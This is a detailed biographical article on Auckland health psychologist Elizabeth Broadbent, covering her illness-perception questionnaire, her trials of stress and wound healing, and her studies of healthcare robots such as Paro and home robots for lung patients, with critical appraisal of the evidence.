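# Elizabeth Broadbent: health psychologist and researcher on how people relate to robots

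## From electrical engineering to a chair in health psychology

Elizabeth Broadbent is a professor in the Department of Psychological Medicine at the University of Auckland in New Zealand. She works in health psychology, the study of how thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect physical health, illness and recovery. Part of her research examines what patients believe about their illnesses and how stress affects wound healing. The rest examines whether robots can help older or chronically ill people. She trained as an electrical engineer before she trained as a psychologist, which partly explains this combination of interests.

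She is also a Senior Fellow at the Collegium Helveticum in Zurich until 15 December 2026. The fellowship began on 1 September, according to the NOMIS Foundation's profile *Elizabeth Broadbent*. The Collegium is an institute for advanced study shared by the University of Zurich, ETH Zurich and the city's arts university. It runs the NOMIS fellowships with the foundation, and the University of Zurich says they bring leading researchers to the city for several months at a time. The scheme started in September 2026, so Broadbent is among its first fellows.

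Her project there is titled "Creating Socially Effective Connections with AI Agents", according to the directory of NetIAS, a network of European institutes for advanced study. The subject is wider than robots, which fits her recent work. The NOMIS profile lists "embodied conversational agents" among her interests. These agents include digital humans, which are animated on-screen characters that talk with users and have a human face and voice. In June 2025 she also told RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that her view of people in relationships with artificial intelligence had changed.

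### Training and first jobs

Broadbent finished an honours degree in electrical and electronic engineering at the University of Canterbury in 1995. According to her NOMIS profile, before her academic career she worked as a support engineer at TransPower, which runs New Zealand's electricity grid, as a design engineer at Robotechnology, and as a researcher at Air New Zealand, where she studied fatigue in international flight operations. The airline job was closer to her later work than the other two because it involved studying people.

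In 2000 she completed a Graduate Diploma in Arts in psychology at Massey University. An MSc in health psychology from Auckland followed in 2002, with first-class honours, and a PhD in the same subject in 2005. The discipline she had entered grew up around problems that medicine had not directly addressed, as the University of Auckland's *Health Psychology Handbook 2021* (2021) tells it. Health professionals increasingly deal with chronic illness, ageing and the difficulties of living with a disability, and all of these have a large psychological part. (They are also, more or less, the conditions of the people to whom she would later take robots.)

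Her master's thesis, *The effects of stress, social support and beliefs on wound healing following surgery*, was in psychoneuroimmunology, the study of how psychological states such as stress affect the nervous, hormonal and immune systems. Wounds are useful to this field because researchers can measure healing in the body, regardless of how stressed patients say they feel. Roger Booth, an Auckland immunologist, was one of her collaborators in this field.

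Broadbent's doctoral thesis, *New approaches to the assessment of illness perceptions*, dealt with patients' own beliefs about an illness, such as its cause, its likely duration and how far it can be controlled. Two people with diabetes may hold different beliefs about it. A patient who expects the disease to pass in a few months has less reason to keep taking tablets than one who expects it to last for life, and a doctor who never asks will not know which of these a patient believes. But asking takes time, and sick people tire of long forms. A year after the thesis, Broadbent (2006) published the nine-item Brief Illness Perception Questionnaire, or Brief IPQ, with Keith Petrie, Jodie Main and John Weinman.

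Her main collaborators on patients' beliefs have been Petrie, a health psychologist in her own department, and Weinman, a health psychologist in London. She continued to study these beliefs after she began researching robots. *Illness cognition assessment* (Kaptein and Broadbent, 2014) is the chapter on measuring them in a handbook that Weinman helped to edit.

The International Congress of Behavioral Medicine gave Broadbent its Early Career Award in Germany in 2004, before she had her doctorate, and the University of Auckland gave her an Early Career Research Excellence Award in 2008.

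### Why she left engineering, and how the robots came back

Neither thesis involves robots, but Broadbent traces her career back to them. She told Knowable Magazine that she grew up reading Isaac Asimov and Harry Harrison, became fascinated by fictional robots that helped people, and took an engineering degree as a result. In a 2017 radio interview quoted in CARES's *Improving Health Using Robots* (2017), she said she liked that Asimov's robots were "completely selfless" and did everything for the sake of humans. She called this her own "idealistic aim".

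When Broadbent graduated in the mid-1990s, there were hardly any social robots, which are designed to interact with people through speech, expression, touch or movement. The robotics jobs on offer were with industrial machines, which did not interest her, so she worked as an engineer for a few years and then went back to university. By 2005, when she became a lecturer, robots were "much more social", and she began to work with engineers on what the robots should do and whether people found their behaviour acceptable.

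This explains why she gave up on engineering, but not fully why she chose health psychology, and the biographies give different reasons for that choice. According to the University of Auckland's *Can robots earn our trust and why that matters* (2020), she went back to study psychology because she wanted to make humanlike robots. The Auckland Writers Festival's *Elizabeth Broadbent* (2024) attributes the choice to an interest in psychoneuroimmunology, after which she took her two Auckland degrees.

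Both explanations can be true, but her theses support the second, at least for the years up to 2005. Someone who had gone back only to build better robots would probably not have spent the time on surgical wounds and questionnaires. Her description of health psychology to Knowable Magazine, as how the brain interacts with the body, also supports the second, since it is closer to psychoneuroimmunology than to the discipline as a whole. Most likely, her interest in robots led her into engineering, her interest in the body led her into psychology, and she combined the two once there were robots worth studying.

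When Knowable Magazine asked Broadbent what robot she would want for herself, she chose one that could converse very easily but did not look too human, something like C-3PO from *Star Wars*. She seems to have wanted a humanlike manner more than a humanlike appearance.

By then, human-robot interaction, the study of how people perceive, use and respond to robots, had plenty of work for someone with her mix of training. A robot has to approach people without seeming aggressive or interrupting a conversation. Eye contact shows who is listening and whose turn it is to speak next. People follow these social rules without thinking, but engineers have to write them down before a robot can follow them. Robots are also useful in psychology experiments because two robots, unlike two human carers, can be identical in everything except one feature, such as personality. Any difference in how people respond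 must then come from that feature.

### The partnership with Bruce MacDonald

Her main partner in this work is Bruce MacDonald, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Auckland. According to an article by Julianne Evans, who spoke with both of them, they met at a seminar and discovered a shared interest in how robots and people could work together. Both had studied electrical and electronic engineering at Canterbury, but MacDonald had stayed in engineering and kept up an interest in artificial intelligence and machine learning. By 2018 they had worked together for more than a decade.

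Broadbent designs the research and carries out the studies of how people and robots interact. MacDonald designs the robots' software with his team at CARES, the university's Centre for Automation and Robotic Engineering Science. At the time of the Evans article, CARES had 30 staff from the faculties of health, engineering and science. The University of Auckland's *Centre for Automation and Robotic Engineering Science* lists healthcare among the centre's areas of work, alongside manufacturing, education and the primary industries.

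The South Korean firm Yujin Robot supplied the machines for the Healthbots project, which CARES's *Healthbots* describes as the work of around 22 researchers. The University of Auckland and a Korean research institute, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, integrated the components and wrote software for jobs such as monitoring vital signs, reminding people to take their medication and detecting falls. Broadbent told Knowable Magazine that several of the Korean models were originally made for other purposes, such as working with kindergarten children or serving drinks in cafés. The team adapted these basic models for healthcare. What the robots did for patients therefore depended a good deal on the software, and a health psychologist could help decide what that software should do.

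Engineers cannot tell from a robot's design how patients will respond to it, so someone also has to find out from the patients. In one home trial with lung patients, many of those who had a robot named it, and some felt that it had a personality. This is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. It can make a reminder to use an inhaler feel like company, but it can also put people off. Evans reports that three of the 25 patients with robots found it unnerving to have one in the house.

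Whether MacDonald or Broadbent leads depends on the work. MacDonald headed the Auckland team in a project with Korean universities and companies on robots for people with mild cognitive impairment and dementia. *Evaluating Robots in Healthcare*, by Broadbent, Kerse and colleagues, lists Broadbent as an associate investigator on that project. Broadbent tends to lead the papers about how people respond to robots. *Attitudes towards health-care robots in a retirement village*, by Broadbent, Tamagawa and colleagues, lists her first and MacDonald last.

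Ngaire Kerse, who appears on both, works in Auckland's Department of General Practice and Primary Health Care and specialises in the health of older people. The partnership needed her expertise because training in engineering or psychology doesn't cover the problems an 85-year-old has in a rest home. Kate Loveys, an Auckland health psychology researcher, is Broadbent's main collaborator on the more recent studies of digital humans.

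MacDonald thinks the group stands out for putting robots into real-world conditions, while many other researchers keep them in the laboratory. Field evaluation is also central to the work of the University of Auckland's *Centre for Automation and Robotic Engineering Sciences* (CARES). Running a clean comparison is much harder in a retirement home than in a laboratory. In *Human-Robot Interaction Research to Improve Quality*, Broadbent, Jayawardena and colleagues describe, as part of their account of the programme, the research design problems that became apparent once they tested robots in a retirement home.

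The two partners also seem to agree on the robots' purpose. MacDonald told Evans that robots "can never be substitutes for people" and should help when no person is there. Broadbent's picture of selfless robots, drawn from Asimov, is a warmer version of much the same idea.

### Promotions, visits abroad and honours

Broadbent has spent her whole academic career in one department. She was a lecturer from 2005 to 2009, a senior lecturer from 2010 to 2015 and an associate professor from 2016 to 2018, and became a professor in 2019.

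She spent most of her time abroad in and around Boston. In 2010 she held visiting positions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in psychology at Harvard. She returned in 2017 on a Fulbright award to Tufts University. Fulbright New Zealand's *Elizabeth Broadbent* gives her topic there as the design of companion robots, social robots whose main purpose is company or comfort, to improve health. Danielle Feerst, a Tufts student, travelled to New Zealand to help collect data for a study of companion robots in rural schools.

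Broadbent gave her inaugural lecture as a professor on 6 August 2019. It was about robots, whereas her doctorate fourteen years earlier had been about questionnaires. The University of Auckland announced that the talk would cover how people interact with healthcare robots in the laboratory, at home and in healthcare settings, the companionship people feel with them, and what should concern anyone who uses the technology.

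The Royal Society Te Apārangi, New Zealand's national academy, then elected her a Fellow. Some biographies date this to 2021 and others to 2022. The Society's *Researchers and scholars at the top of their fields elected as Fellows*, published on 18 March 2022, explains that the 23 new Fellows were the 2021 cohort, announced in 2022. In the same year, the Academy of Behavioral Medicine Research in the United States also made her a Fellow.

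In giving its reasons, the society called the development and testing of healthcare robots one of her most notable contributions, "especially for improving outcomes in rest-home and dementia care and chronic illness". It singled out her use of "mental attributions", the mental qualities people ascribe to a robot, to match a robot's characteristics to a person's personality, attitudes and need for companionship. It also named her tools for assessing illness perceptions, her new interventions, and her studies of how psychological interventions affect inflammation and wound healing.

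The phrase about improving outcomes in the fellowship citation is a stronger claim than Broadbent herself had made. In an interview about her 2017 review of the field, Knowable Magazine asked her whether there was good evidence that social robots help people. She answered that most studies in healthcare were observational and small. The exception she gave was Paro, a robot seal that had been around long enough for a number of randomised controlled trials, which assign participants by chance to an intervention or a comparison group. Even for Paro, she said, the evidence of benefit was only beginning to come out.

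## Studies of illness beliefs, stress and wound healing

### The Brief IPQ

People with asthma who believe they have the disease only when they are wheezing are much less likely than other patients to use a preventer inhaler every day. The psychologist Howard Leventhal developed the self-regulatory model to explain behaviour of this kind. In the model, a symptom or diagnosis prompts both ideas about the illness and feelings such as fear or anger. People then respond, for example by taking tablets, resting or ignoring the problem, and judge whether that helped. Their judgment changes what they believe, and the cycle starts again.

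Early researchers in this field found that patients' ideas about their illness fall along five dimensions: identity (the illness's name and symptoms), cause, duration, control, and consequences for the patient's life. Researchers first asked about these in interviews and later used questionnaires. By 2002 the standard questionnaire had more than 80 items, which was too long for very ill patients and for studies that questioned the same people several times or gave them many other forms to fill in.

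*The Brief Illness Perception Questionnaire* (Broadbent, Petrie and colleagues, 2006) replaced each part of the long form with one summary question. Patients answer eight of the nine items by circling a number from 0 to 10. For the ninth, they list the three most important causes of their illness in order. Each numbered item measures one belief, and a higher number means more of what it measures, so a high score is reassuring on some items and worrying on others.

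The table shows how this works for an invented patient, Alan, who is 56 and about to go home after a heart attack. The last column gives real averages from the 103 heart-attack patients in the 2006 paper.

| Belief | What the item asks | 0 to 10 | Alan (invented) | Real average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | How much the illness affects your life | not at all to severely | 7 | 4.1 |
| Timeline | How long it will continue | a very short time to forever | 9 | 7.2 |
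| Personal control | How much control you have over it | none to an extreme amount | 2 | 7.7 |
| Treatment control | How much treatment can help | not at all to extremely | 9 | 8.8 |
| Identity | How much you experience symptoms | none to many severe ones | 3 | 3.1 |
| Concern | How concerned you are | not at all to extremely | 9 | 6.2 |
| Understanding | How well you understand it | not at all to very clearly | 4 | 8.0 |
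| Emotional response | How much it affects you emotionally | not at all to extremely | 7 | 4.2 |
| Cause | The three main causes, in order | written answer | stress at work, family history, bad luck | none |

Alan has as much faith in his treatment as most patients, but he thinks there is almost nothing he can do himself. The causes he lists fit this belief, since he could not easily change any of them. Heart patients who blame stress or their genes are less inclined to change their habits than those who blame their lifestyle. Suppose Alan also smokes. A nurse who read this form would know to talk to him about smoking and exercise, and would not need to persuade him to take his tablets.

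His scores also illustrate an odd result. Among the real heart patients, those with more concern went back to work more slowly, but so did those with more faith in treatment, which one would expect to help. Similarly, in people with type 2 diabetes, a stronger sense of personal control was associated with better blood glucose, while a stronger belief in treatment was associated with worse. Broadbent and colleagues suggest that the treatment item may measure a belief that other people control one's health. Another possible explanation is that sicker patients get more treatment and so think more about it.

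### How well the short form measures beliefs

A drawback of the short form is that it measures each belief with a single question. In the 2006 paper, kidney patients answered the questions again three or six weeks later to check whether their answers stayed the same. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.75, where 1 would mean that the two sets of answers rose and fell exactly together. The paper describes this as good, which seems generous for the two weakest results, personal control at six weeks (0.42) and understanding at three weeks (0.48). However, beliefs can change in that time.

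The new item on personal control had a different problem. It correlated only modestly (0.33) with the long form's personal control scale, and about as strongly (0.34) with its treatment control scale. Broadbent and her colleagues argued that the new question might be the better one, because it correlated at 0.61 with diabetes patients' confidence that they could manage their disease, while the long scale showed no significant link.

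Nine years later, Broadbent, Wilkes and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the Brief Illness Perception Questionnaire*, collected 188 papers that had used the scale, in 36 countries and 26 languages. Their conclusion was favourable, though they listed a fair number of weaknesses. Three of the six authors, Broadbent, Petrie and Weinman, had created the scale and so had a stake in the result, although they declared no financial interest.

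On validity, the pooled results matched the theory's predictions. Patients who expected serious consequences were more likely to be depressed (a correlation of 0.41) and anxious (0.36), and those who felt more in control had better long-term blood glucose. However, the strength of these links varied widely between studies, and some links partly reflect overlap between the measures. Asking how much an illness affects your life is close to asking about your quality of life, so the answers will correlate whether or not the theory is right. Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and note a similar one between concern and anxiety.

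Studies that measured beliefs first and outcomes later are therefore more useful. The review found 20 of these, and the nine-question scale predicted at least one outcome in 19 of them. For example, cancer patients who expected worse consequences were slower to return to work, and people who expected a longer illness recovered more slowly from surgery. These results don't show that the beliefs caused the worse outcomes, because some of those patients may have been more seriously ill and judged their prospects correctly.

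The review also examined sensitivity to change, or whether scores change when an intervention changes what patients think. Every item changed in at least one of 13 randomised controlled trials, though this is a weak test. Personal control changed most often, and beliefs about causes changed in all three trials that measured them. Yet 101 of the studies omitted the cause item, probably because written answers take longer to analyse.

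Another 43 had added items into a combined score, which the review advises caution about. In Alan's case, a total would blend his trust in his doctors with his lack of trust in himself, so the nurse would no longer know what to talk to him about.

Trials that try to change beliefs are better evidence that beliefs affect behaviour. In one, which Broadbent worked on with Petrie and Weinman, young adults with asthma received text messages aimed at their own misconceptions. Their beliefs changed, they took their preventer medication more reliably, and the improvement lasted six months after the messages stopped.

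The sharpest criticism of the scale is that patients may not understand it. In *What do people think about when they answer the Brief Illness Perception Questionnaire?*, van Oort, Schröder and French (2011) asked 17 patients in physiotherapy or exercise programmes to think aloud as they filled it in. The researchers counted 88 problems. About half were slips such as stumbling over a question or rereading it, and in eight cases the patient misunderstood the question. The questions on identity, personal control and understanding caused the most difficulty. The scale has only one question for each belief, so no other answer can correct for a misunderstood one. The researchers doubted that the questions measured what they were supposed to.

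Broadbent, Ad Kaptein and Petrie replied the same year in "Double Dutch", objecting that the study had used the wrong instructions and a Dutch translation with confusing wording. The objection is fair, and a bad translation could easily account for the stumbling. It is less convincing as a full answer, because personal control and understanding were also the least stable items among the Auckland kidney patients, who presumably had the English version. A think-aloud study in English would settle more than either paper did. In the 2015 review, Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge a related complaint, that the items came from the older questionnaire and not from interviews with patients.

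### Stress before a hernia operation

In her work on wounds, Broadbent looks for the effects of stress in tissue, whereas most outcomes in the questionnaire studies are self-reported by patients.

A 1995 American study, *Slowing of wound healing by psychological stress*, had already shown that this was possible. The researchers made a small skin wound on 13 women who were caring for relatives with dementia and on 13 similar women who were not. The carers' wounds took about 49 days to heal, compared with about 39 for the other women. The carers' white blood cells also responded more weakly in a test of interleukin-1, a signalling protein that helps start wound repair.

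Nobody had yet tried this with surgical patients. Broadbent, then a PhD student, studied 47 adults having hernia operations at North Shore Hospital in Auckland, with Petrie, Roger Booth and the surgeon Pat Alley. Walsh reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that the researchers interviewed patients about a week before surgery. They asked how much stress the patients had been under in the past month and, separately, how worried they were about the operation. After surgery, they measured interleukin-1 in fluid from the wound, along with an enzyme that breaks down part of the damaged tissue so that new cells can move in and collagen can form.

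In the study, published in 2003, patients who had reported more stress had less interleukin-1. Those who had worried more about the operation had less of the enzyme, and they also reported more pain and a longer recovery. Interleukin-1 and the enzyme are involved in different parts of the repair process.

The study could not show that stress caused slower healing. The researchers measured stress before the operation, so the surgical wound cannot have produced it. But they did not decide who was stressed, and stressed people differ from calm ones in other ways. A patient with a more painful hernia or poorer general health might be more anxious and also heal more slowly, without the anxiety affecting the healing. Smoking and poor sleep may slow healing independently of stress, or stress may slow healing through them, and it is hard to tell which from a study of this design. Broadbent was careful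 about this at the time, telling Walsh that hospitals might be able to help "if future research confirms what we have found".

More studies of the same kind could not remove the difficulty. *Psychological stress and wound healing in humans* (2009), a meta-analysis of such studies, estimated a fairly strong correlation of −0.42 between stress and healing, and it too called for experiments.

### Trials of relaxation and writing

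A randomised trial avoids the problem because smokers and poor sleepers should end up in both groups. Broadbent later used the same design to test robots. *A brief relaxation intervention reduces stress and improves surgical wound healing response* (2011, in print 2012) reported her first randomised trial on surgical wounds. The patients were awaiting keyhole surgery to remove their gallbladders. Half received standard care. The others also had a 45-minute session of relaxation and guided imagery, and took home recordings to play for three days before the operation and seven days after. According to Scientific American, some of the exercises involved picturing oxygen and nutrients travelling to the wound.

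During the operation, the surgeons placed a small porous tube in the wound and removed it a week later. New tissue grows into the tube, so the researchers could measure how much hydroxyproline was in the tube. Hydroxyproline is a component of collagen, the protein that gives healed tissue its strength, and more of it suggests better healing.

The relaxation group had more hydroxyproline. The difference between the averages was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.66), so the data are compatible with both a worthwhile benefit and almost none. The trial was also small. The team planned for 90 patients, according to the registry entry *The Effects of Stress Reduction on Surgical Wound Healing*, but assigned 75, of whom 60 finished. The statistics reported for hydroxyproline imply that only about 45 patients were included in that comparison.

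Perceived stress fell in the relaxation group compared with the other patients, as expected. But the patients whose stress fell most did not have the most hydroxyproline, an early marker of healing, which would have been the expected pattern if relaxation worked by lowering stress. The questionnaire may have been too crude to measure the kind of stress that affects wounds, or the sessions may have helped in another way, such as through better sleep or an hour of a psychologist's attention, which the standard-care group did not get. The trial supports the claim that the intervention improved an early marker of healing, but it doesn't show how.

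For the next trial, *Expressive writing and wound healing in older adults* (2013), Heidi Koschwanez, Broadbent and their colleagues recruited 49 healthy adults aged 64 to 97. For 20 minutes a day on three consecutive days, one group wrote about upsetting events in their lives and the other about their daily activities. Two weeks later, the researchers used a 4 mm punch biopsy to make a small round wound on each participant's inner arm, and photographed it as it closed.

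On day 11, wounds had fully healed in 16 of the 21 people in the expressive-writing group (76.2%) and 8 of the 19 in the other group (42.1%). The comparison covered only 40 people, so the result is not decisive. Broadbent told Scientific American that the writing probably helped people make sense of the events and reduced their distress, but the trial's measurements give that explanation little support. The groups did not differ in how their stress, depressive symptoms, health habits or inflammatory responses changed. People who slept more in the week before the biopsy healed faster, whichever group they were in.

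Broadbent also took part in a larger trial, *The effects of expressive writing before or after punch biopsy on wound healing*, which tested whether people could do the writing after the wound. This would suit hospitals better, since patients can't prepare for accidents or urgent operations. The 122 participants were aged 18 to 55. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that after ten days, 52% of those who wrote about their feelings before the biopsy had healed, compared with 27% of those who did so afterwards and 15% of those who wrote neutral accounts beforehand. The benefit therefore appeared again in a younger group, but mainly when people wrote before the biopsy.

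Expressive writing did not improve healing in patients waiting for planned surgery. Koschwanez, Robinson and colleagues (2017), again including Broadbent, assigned 76 patients to expressive or neutral writing in the two weeks before weight-loss surgery. The main outcome was hydroxyproline, a marker of healing also used in the gallbladder trial. Patients in the neutral group, who wrote about their daily activities, had significantly more of it. Nobody had predicted this, and it may be a fluke because only 54 patients completed the study, but the result makes it hard to keep recommending expressive writing to surgical patients. Healing after a biopsy in a healthy arm may be a poor guide to healing after an operation.

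Broadbent co-authored *The effects of psychological interventions on wound healing* (2017), a review of 19 randomised trials. The results were most promising for relaxation and for surgical patients. The review also found signs that trials with negative results had gone unpublished, so the true benefit may be smaller than the published one.

More recent work has tried to separate the states of mind that earlier researchers often grouped together as stress. O'Donovan, Capobianco and colleagues (2025), in *Relationships between anxiety, depression and wound healing outcomes in adults*, found that depression roughly doubled the odds of delayed healing, with a wide margin of error, and that anxiety had no significant effect. The anxiety result fits poorly with the 2003 findings on worried hernia patients, although anxiety has been studied less than depression. Only three of the 55 studies they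 reviewed were randomised trials, so most of this evidence has the same weakness as the hernia study.

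## Experiments and trials with healthcare robots

By the late 2000s, older people had welcomed some healthcare robots and rejected others. Broadbent, Stafford and MacDonald (2009) reviewed the research on how people respond to these robots, listed the factors that influence the response, and considered how designers might improve it. Rebecca Stafford, the second author, also wrote her Auckland doctorate on older people's acceptance of robots. But people may accept a robot that does nothing for their health. Over the next decade, the Auckland group mostly studied acceptance in its laboratory experiments, and also looked for effects on health in its field trials.

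### Faces, tablets and perceived minds

Several of the laboratory studies used a blood pressure check, a real healthcare task that may also reveal unease. *Attitudes and Reactions to a Healthcare Robot* (Broadbent, Kuo and colleagues, 2010) compared checks by a robot and by a medical student in people over 40. In 2011 the group reported that people who had imagined a healthcare robot as humanlike had higher blood pressure during the check than people who had imagined a machine. People's expectations of the robot seemed to matter, as well as what it did.

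Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues then varied the robot's face in *Robots with Display Screens* (2013). Thirty students and staff, with an average age of 22, each had three visits from the same PeopleBot, a wheeled robot with a screen. Each time, it came into the room, explained how to put on a blood pressure cuff, read out the result and left. On one visit the screen showed a humanlike face made from a photograph of a male student. On another it showed the same face with a silver surface and blank holes for eyes, and on another only the words "healthcare robot". The order was random.

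After each visit, the participants filled in a questionnaire on mind perception, the degree to which people judge that something can think and act (agency) or feel (experience). Daniel Wegner, a Harvard psychologist and co-author of the study, had helped develop the original version. Three questions covered agency (whether the robot could think, recognise emotions and communicate) and three covered experience (whether it could feel pleasure, feel pain and be conscious). Participants answered each question on a scale from 1 to 7, so the total scores for agency and experience could each range from 3 to 21. They also rated the robot in other ways, and the table gives the average scores.

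| Measure | Scale | Humanlike face | Silver face | No face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as favourite | 30 people | 18 | 3 | 9 |
| Humanlike | 0 to 100 | 49 | 39 | 22 |
| Alive | 0 to 100 | 41 | 31 | 20 |
| Eerie | 0 to 100 | 40 | 54 | not asked |
| Sociable | 0 to 6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Amiable | 0 to 4 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Trustworthy | 0 to 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

People saw more agency and experience in the robot when it had either face than when it had none, which is fairly good evidence that adding a face adds some perceived mind. But the humanlike face did not score significantly higher than the silver one on either measure, so the claim in the study's subtitle that people see more mind in a robot with "a more humanlike face display" goes a little beyond the data.

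The uncanny valley is the idea that robots look eerie when they are nearly but not quite human. Wegner and a colleague had proposed that such robots disturb people by seeming able to feel. The results went against this explanation, as eeriness had no significant link with perceived experience, agency or humanlikeness. People who found the humanlike face eerie also found the robot less sociable, less amiable and less trustworthy. The silver face may have come last because of its empty eye sockets, which Broadbent and colleagues concede were perhaps a poor way to simplify the eyes. Blood pressure did not differ between the three versions.

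A 2020 University of Auckland article cited this experiment as the evidence for Broadbent's statement that healthcare robots "are better accepted if they look human". That statement is too broad, because the participants were mostly young adults, and retirement-village residents in another of the group's studies preferred a robot that was not humanlike. Even the favourite scored only 49 out of 100 for humanlikeness, and nine of the 30 participants preferred a screen with no face. Each visit was brief, so the ratings are first impressions.

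In another laboratory study, *People respond better to robots than computer tablets delivering healthcare instructions* (2015), Mann, MacDonald and colleagues, including Broadbent, tested whether a robot had an advantage over a cheaper tablet giving the same instructions. Broadbent's group later cited the study as preliminary evidence that people follow health instructions from a robot more than from a computer. The content of the instructions cannot explain the difference, but the robot's novelty might, since most people in 2015 had used a tablet and few had spoken to a robot. Only a longer comparison could show whether the advantage lasts, and in 2018 the group was still calling for a comparison with tablets in patients with lung disease.

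Stafford's main study, *Does the Robot Have a Mind?* (2014), examined the question of mind outside the laboratory. She, MacDonald, Broadbent and colleagues invited 25 older people in a retirement village to use a prototype healthcare robot over two weeks. Those with more positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to use it, and so were those who saw less agency in it. This seems at odds with the face experiment, where people attributed the most mind to the most popular robot. Perhaps students enjoy a few minutes with a robot that seems to think, while older people are warier of one that might act on its own where they live.

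The village study usefully measured what people did as well as what they said they liked. But it was small, and people chose whether to use the robot, so some other difference, such as confidence with technology, could explain both their views and their choice. Users' attitudes improved over the two weeks, which suggests that experience helps, though people who had chosen to use the robot were perhaps the easiest to persuade. *Does the Robot Have a Mind?* proposes changing what older people believe about robots to increase use. Broadbent had already taken much the same approach to patients' beliefs about illness.

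### Paro and the robots in aged care

Paro is a robot baby harp seal with white fur. It responds to patting, opens and closes its eyes, moves its tail and makes seal noises. Takanori Shibata invented it, and more than 5,000 had been sold by 2020. Evans reports that, after half-hour sessions, 84% of the 207 pupils in the group's rural schools study wanted Paro at school.

Hayley Robinson, MacDonald, Ngaire Kerse and Broadbent tested whether the companion robot Paro benefits older people in a randomised controlled trial published in 2013. According to the review *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, the trial compared 17 residents who had sessions with Paro to 17 who did crafts, watched films or played bingo. The hour-long sessions took place on two afternoons a week for 12 weeks. The residents were aged 55 to 100, and about half had some cognitive impairment.

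Loneliness fell in the Paro group compared with the other residents. Quality of life did not improve in either the residents' or the staff's ratings. The review also reports a slight fall in depression. Residents touched and talked to Paro more than they did the home's dog, which at least shows they were interested.

A comparison with bingo is better than a comparison with nothing, because both groups got company and a change of routine, but it can't show which part of the sessions helped. The robot's responses may have mattered, or the residents may have just liked holding something soft. Testing a switched-off Paro or an ordinary toy would have separated these explanations. The residents also knew which group they were in when they answered questions about loneliness.

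*How do "robopets" impact the health and well-being of residents*, a 2019 review, makes the loneliness result less certain. It combined the result with that of a study of Aibo, a robot dog. Both studies had found a significant drop in loneliness, but the pooled estimate was −0.51 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.24 to 0.22, which ranges from a large benefit to a small harm. A wide interval is to be expected from two small studies, so this is a reason for doubt but doesn't prove that Paro fails. Still, the University of Auckland's statement that Paro "has been proven to lift mood, reduce anxiety and decrease loneliness" looks premature.

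It is also unclear whether Paro is good value. In *Increasing efficiency and well-being?* (2023), Haltaufderheide, Lucht and colleagues reviewed 39 reports on care robots and similar devices for older people. They found some support for Paro's effects on well-being, depending on the setting and the residents. They found little evidence on efficiency, and it favoured plush toys and placebo devices over the robots.

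The group's next trial in residential care was less encouraging. *Benefits and problems of health-care robots in aged care settings* (2016), by Broadbent and colleagues, reported no significant differences in depression or quality of life between settings with robots and settings with standard care. People could use the robots, called Guide and Cafero, as they wished.

Haltaufderheide and colleagues class this as a controlled trial without randomisation, so differences between the settings could have hidden a benefit. Letting people use the robots freely is realistic, but it weakens the test because a resident who never uses a robot counts the same as one who does. Paro's users had two organised hours with it each week. The difference between the trials' results may be due as much to those organised sessions as to the type of robot.

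### Robots at home with lung patients

The most ambitious trial put robots in the homes of people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a progressive disease that obstructs airflow in the lungs. These patients take only about half of their medication as prescribed, and missed doses make a hospital admission more likely. Broadbent, Garrett and colleagues gave some patients an iRobiQ, a Korean robot with an expressive face and a touchscreen, for four months (*Using Robots at Home to Support Patients With Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*, 2018).

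The robot reminded patients to take their medication, showed videos of their exercises, explained the disease and took weekly measurements of their breathing and blood oxygen. Electronic inhalers recorded each dose and sent the data to a server. If a patient missed more than three doses in a row, the system alerted a physiotherapist, who phoned the patient. In one case, a physiotherapist noticed that a patient had used a reliever inhaler more than 30 times within minutes. The physiotherapist phoned the patient and consulted a clinician, who changed the medication.

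Accounts of the trial's size differ. The University of Auckland's *Robots helped patients with drug and exercise routines* (2018) reports 25 patients with robots and 29 without. The journal paper reports that researchers randomly assigned 60 patients, 30 to each group. They delivered robots to 27 patients, and 25 in the robot group completed the treatment as planned.

The main outcome was days in hospital for breathing problems, and there was no significant difference. Quality of life did not differ significantly either. The positive results were for behaviour:

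- **Inhalers.** Patients with robots took 48.5% of their prescribed doses of long-acting inhalers, against 29.5% in the other group (*P* = .03). After the researchers adjusted for other illnesses and earlier admissions, the gap was about as large but no longer significant (*P* = .07). Only about 45 patients had usable inhaler data.
- **Exercise.** Patients with robots reported doing their exercises about 2.5 more times a week than at the start, while the others reported two fewer. This difference was clearly significant (*P* = .001).

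The inhaler result is more believable than the exercise result because a device counted the doses. The exercise figures depend on patients' memories, and patients whose robot had repeatedly reminded them to exercise may have overstated how much they did. The trial's registration, ANZCTR's *Using robots to reduce hospitalisations in patients with Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*, describes wrist monitors for measuring exercise but does not list exercise among the outcomes. It does list loneliness and the Brief IPQ, Broadbent's own questionnaire on illness beliefs. The 2018 paper reports neither, though they might have shown whether the robot made patients less lonely or changed how they thought about their disease.

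A larger problem is that the robot itself may not have caused the improvement. The comparison group also had electronic inhalers, but no reminders and no physiotherapist watching the data. Physiotherapists spent 49 hours contacting patients in the robot group about medical issues they had spotted through the monitoring. The trial therefore tested the robot, reminders and professional attention together. A tablet with the same software and the same phone calls might have done as well. Patients who used the robot's medication function more also took more of their inhaler doses (a correlation of 0.82), but conscientious people would probably do both.

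Nineteen of the 25 patients interviewed thought the robot was useful, and 15 of those enjoyed its company. One talked with a robot named Bob and patted it on the head. Six did not enjoy having the robot, including one who said it "drove me batty" and another who felt "policed" by the inhaler monitoring. The patients who disliked it tended to be those who already took their medication reliably, and Broadbent and colleagues suggest offering robots to people who struggle to do so. Over the four months, half of the robots had technical problems, and dealing with these took the physiotherapists another 62 hours.

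### The claims about hospital time and costs

The University of Auckland made stronger claims about the COPD trial in its 2020 article, saying that patients with robots "spent less time in hospital" and that investing in the robots "would return 112 per cent of every health dollar spent".

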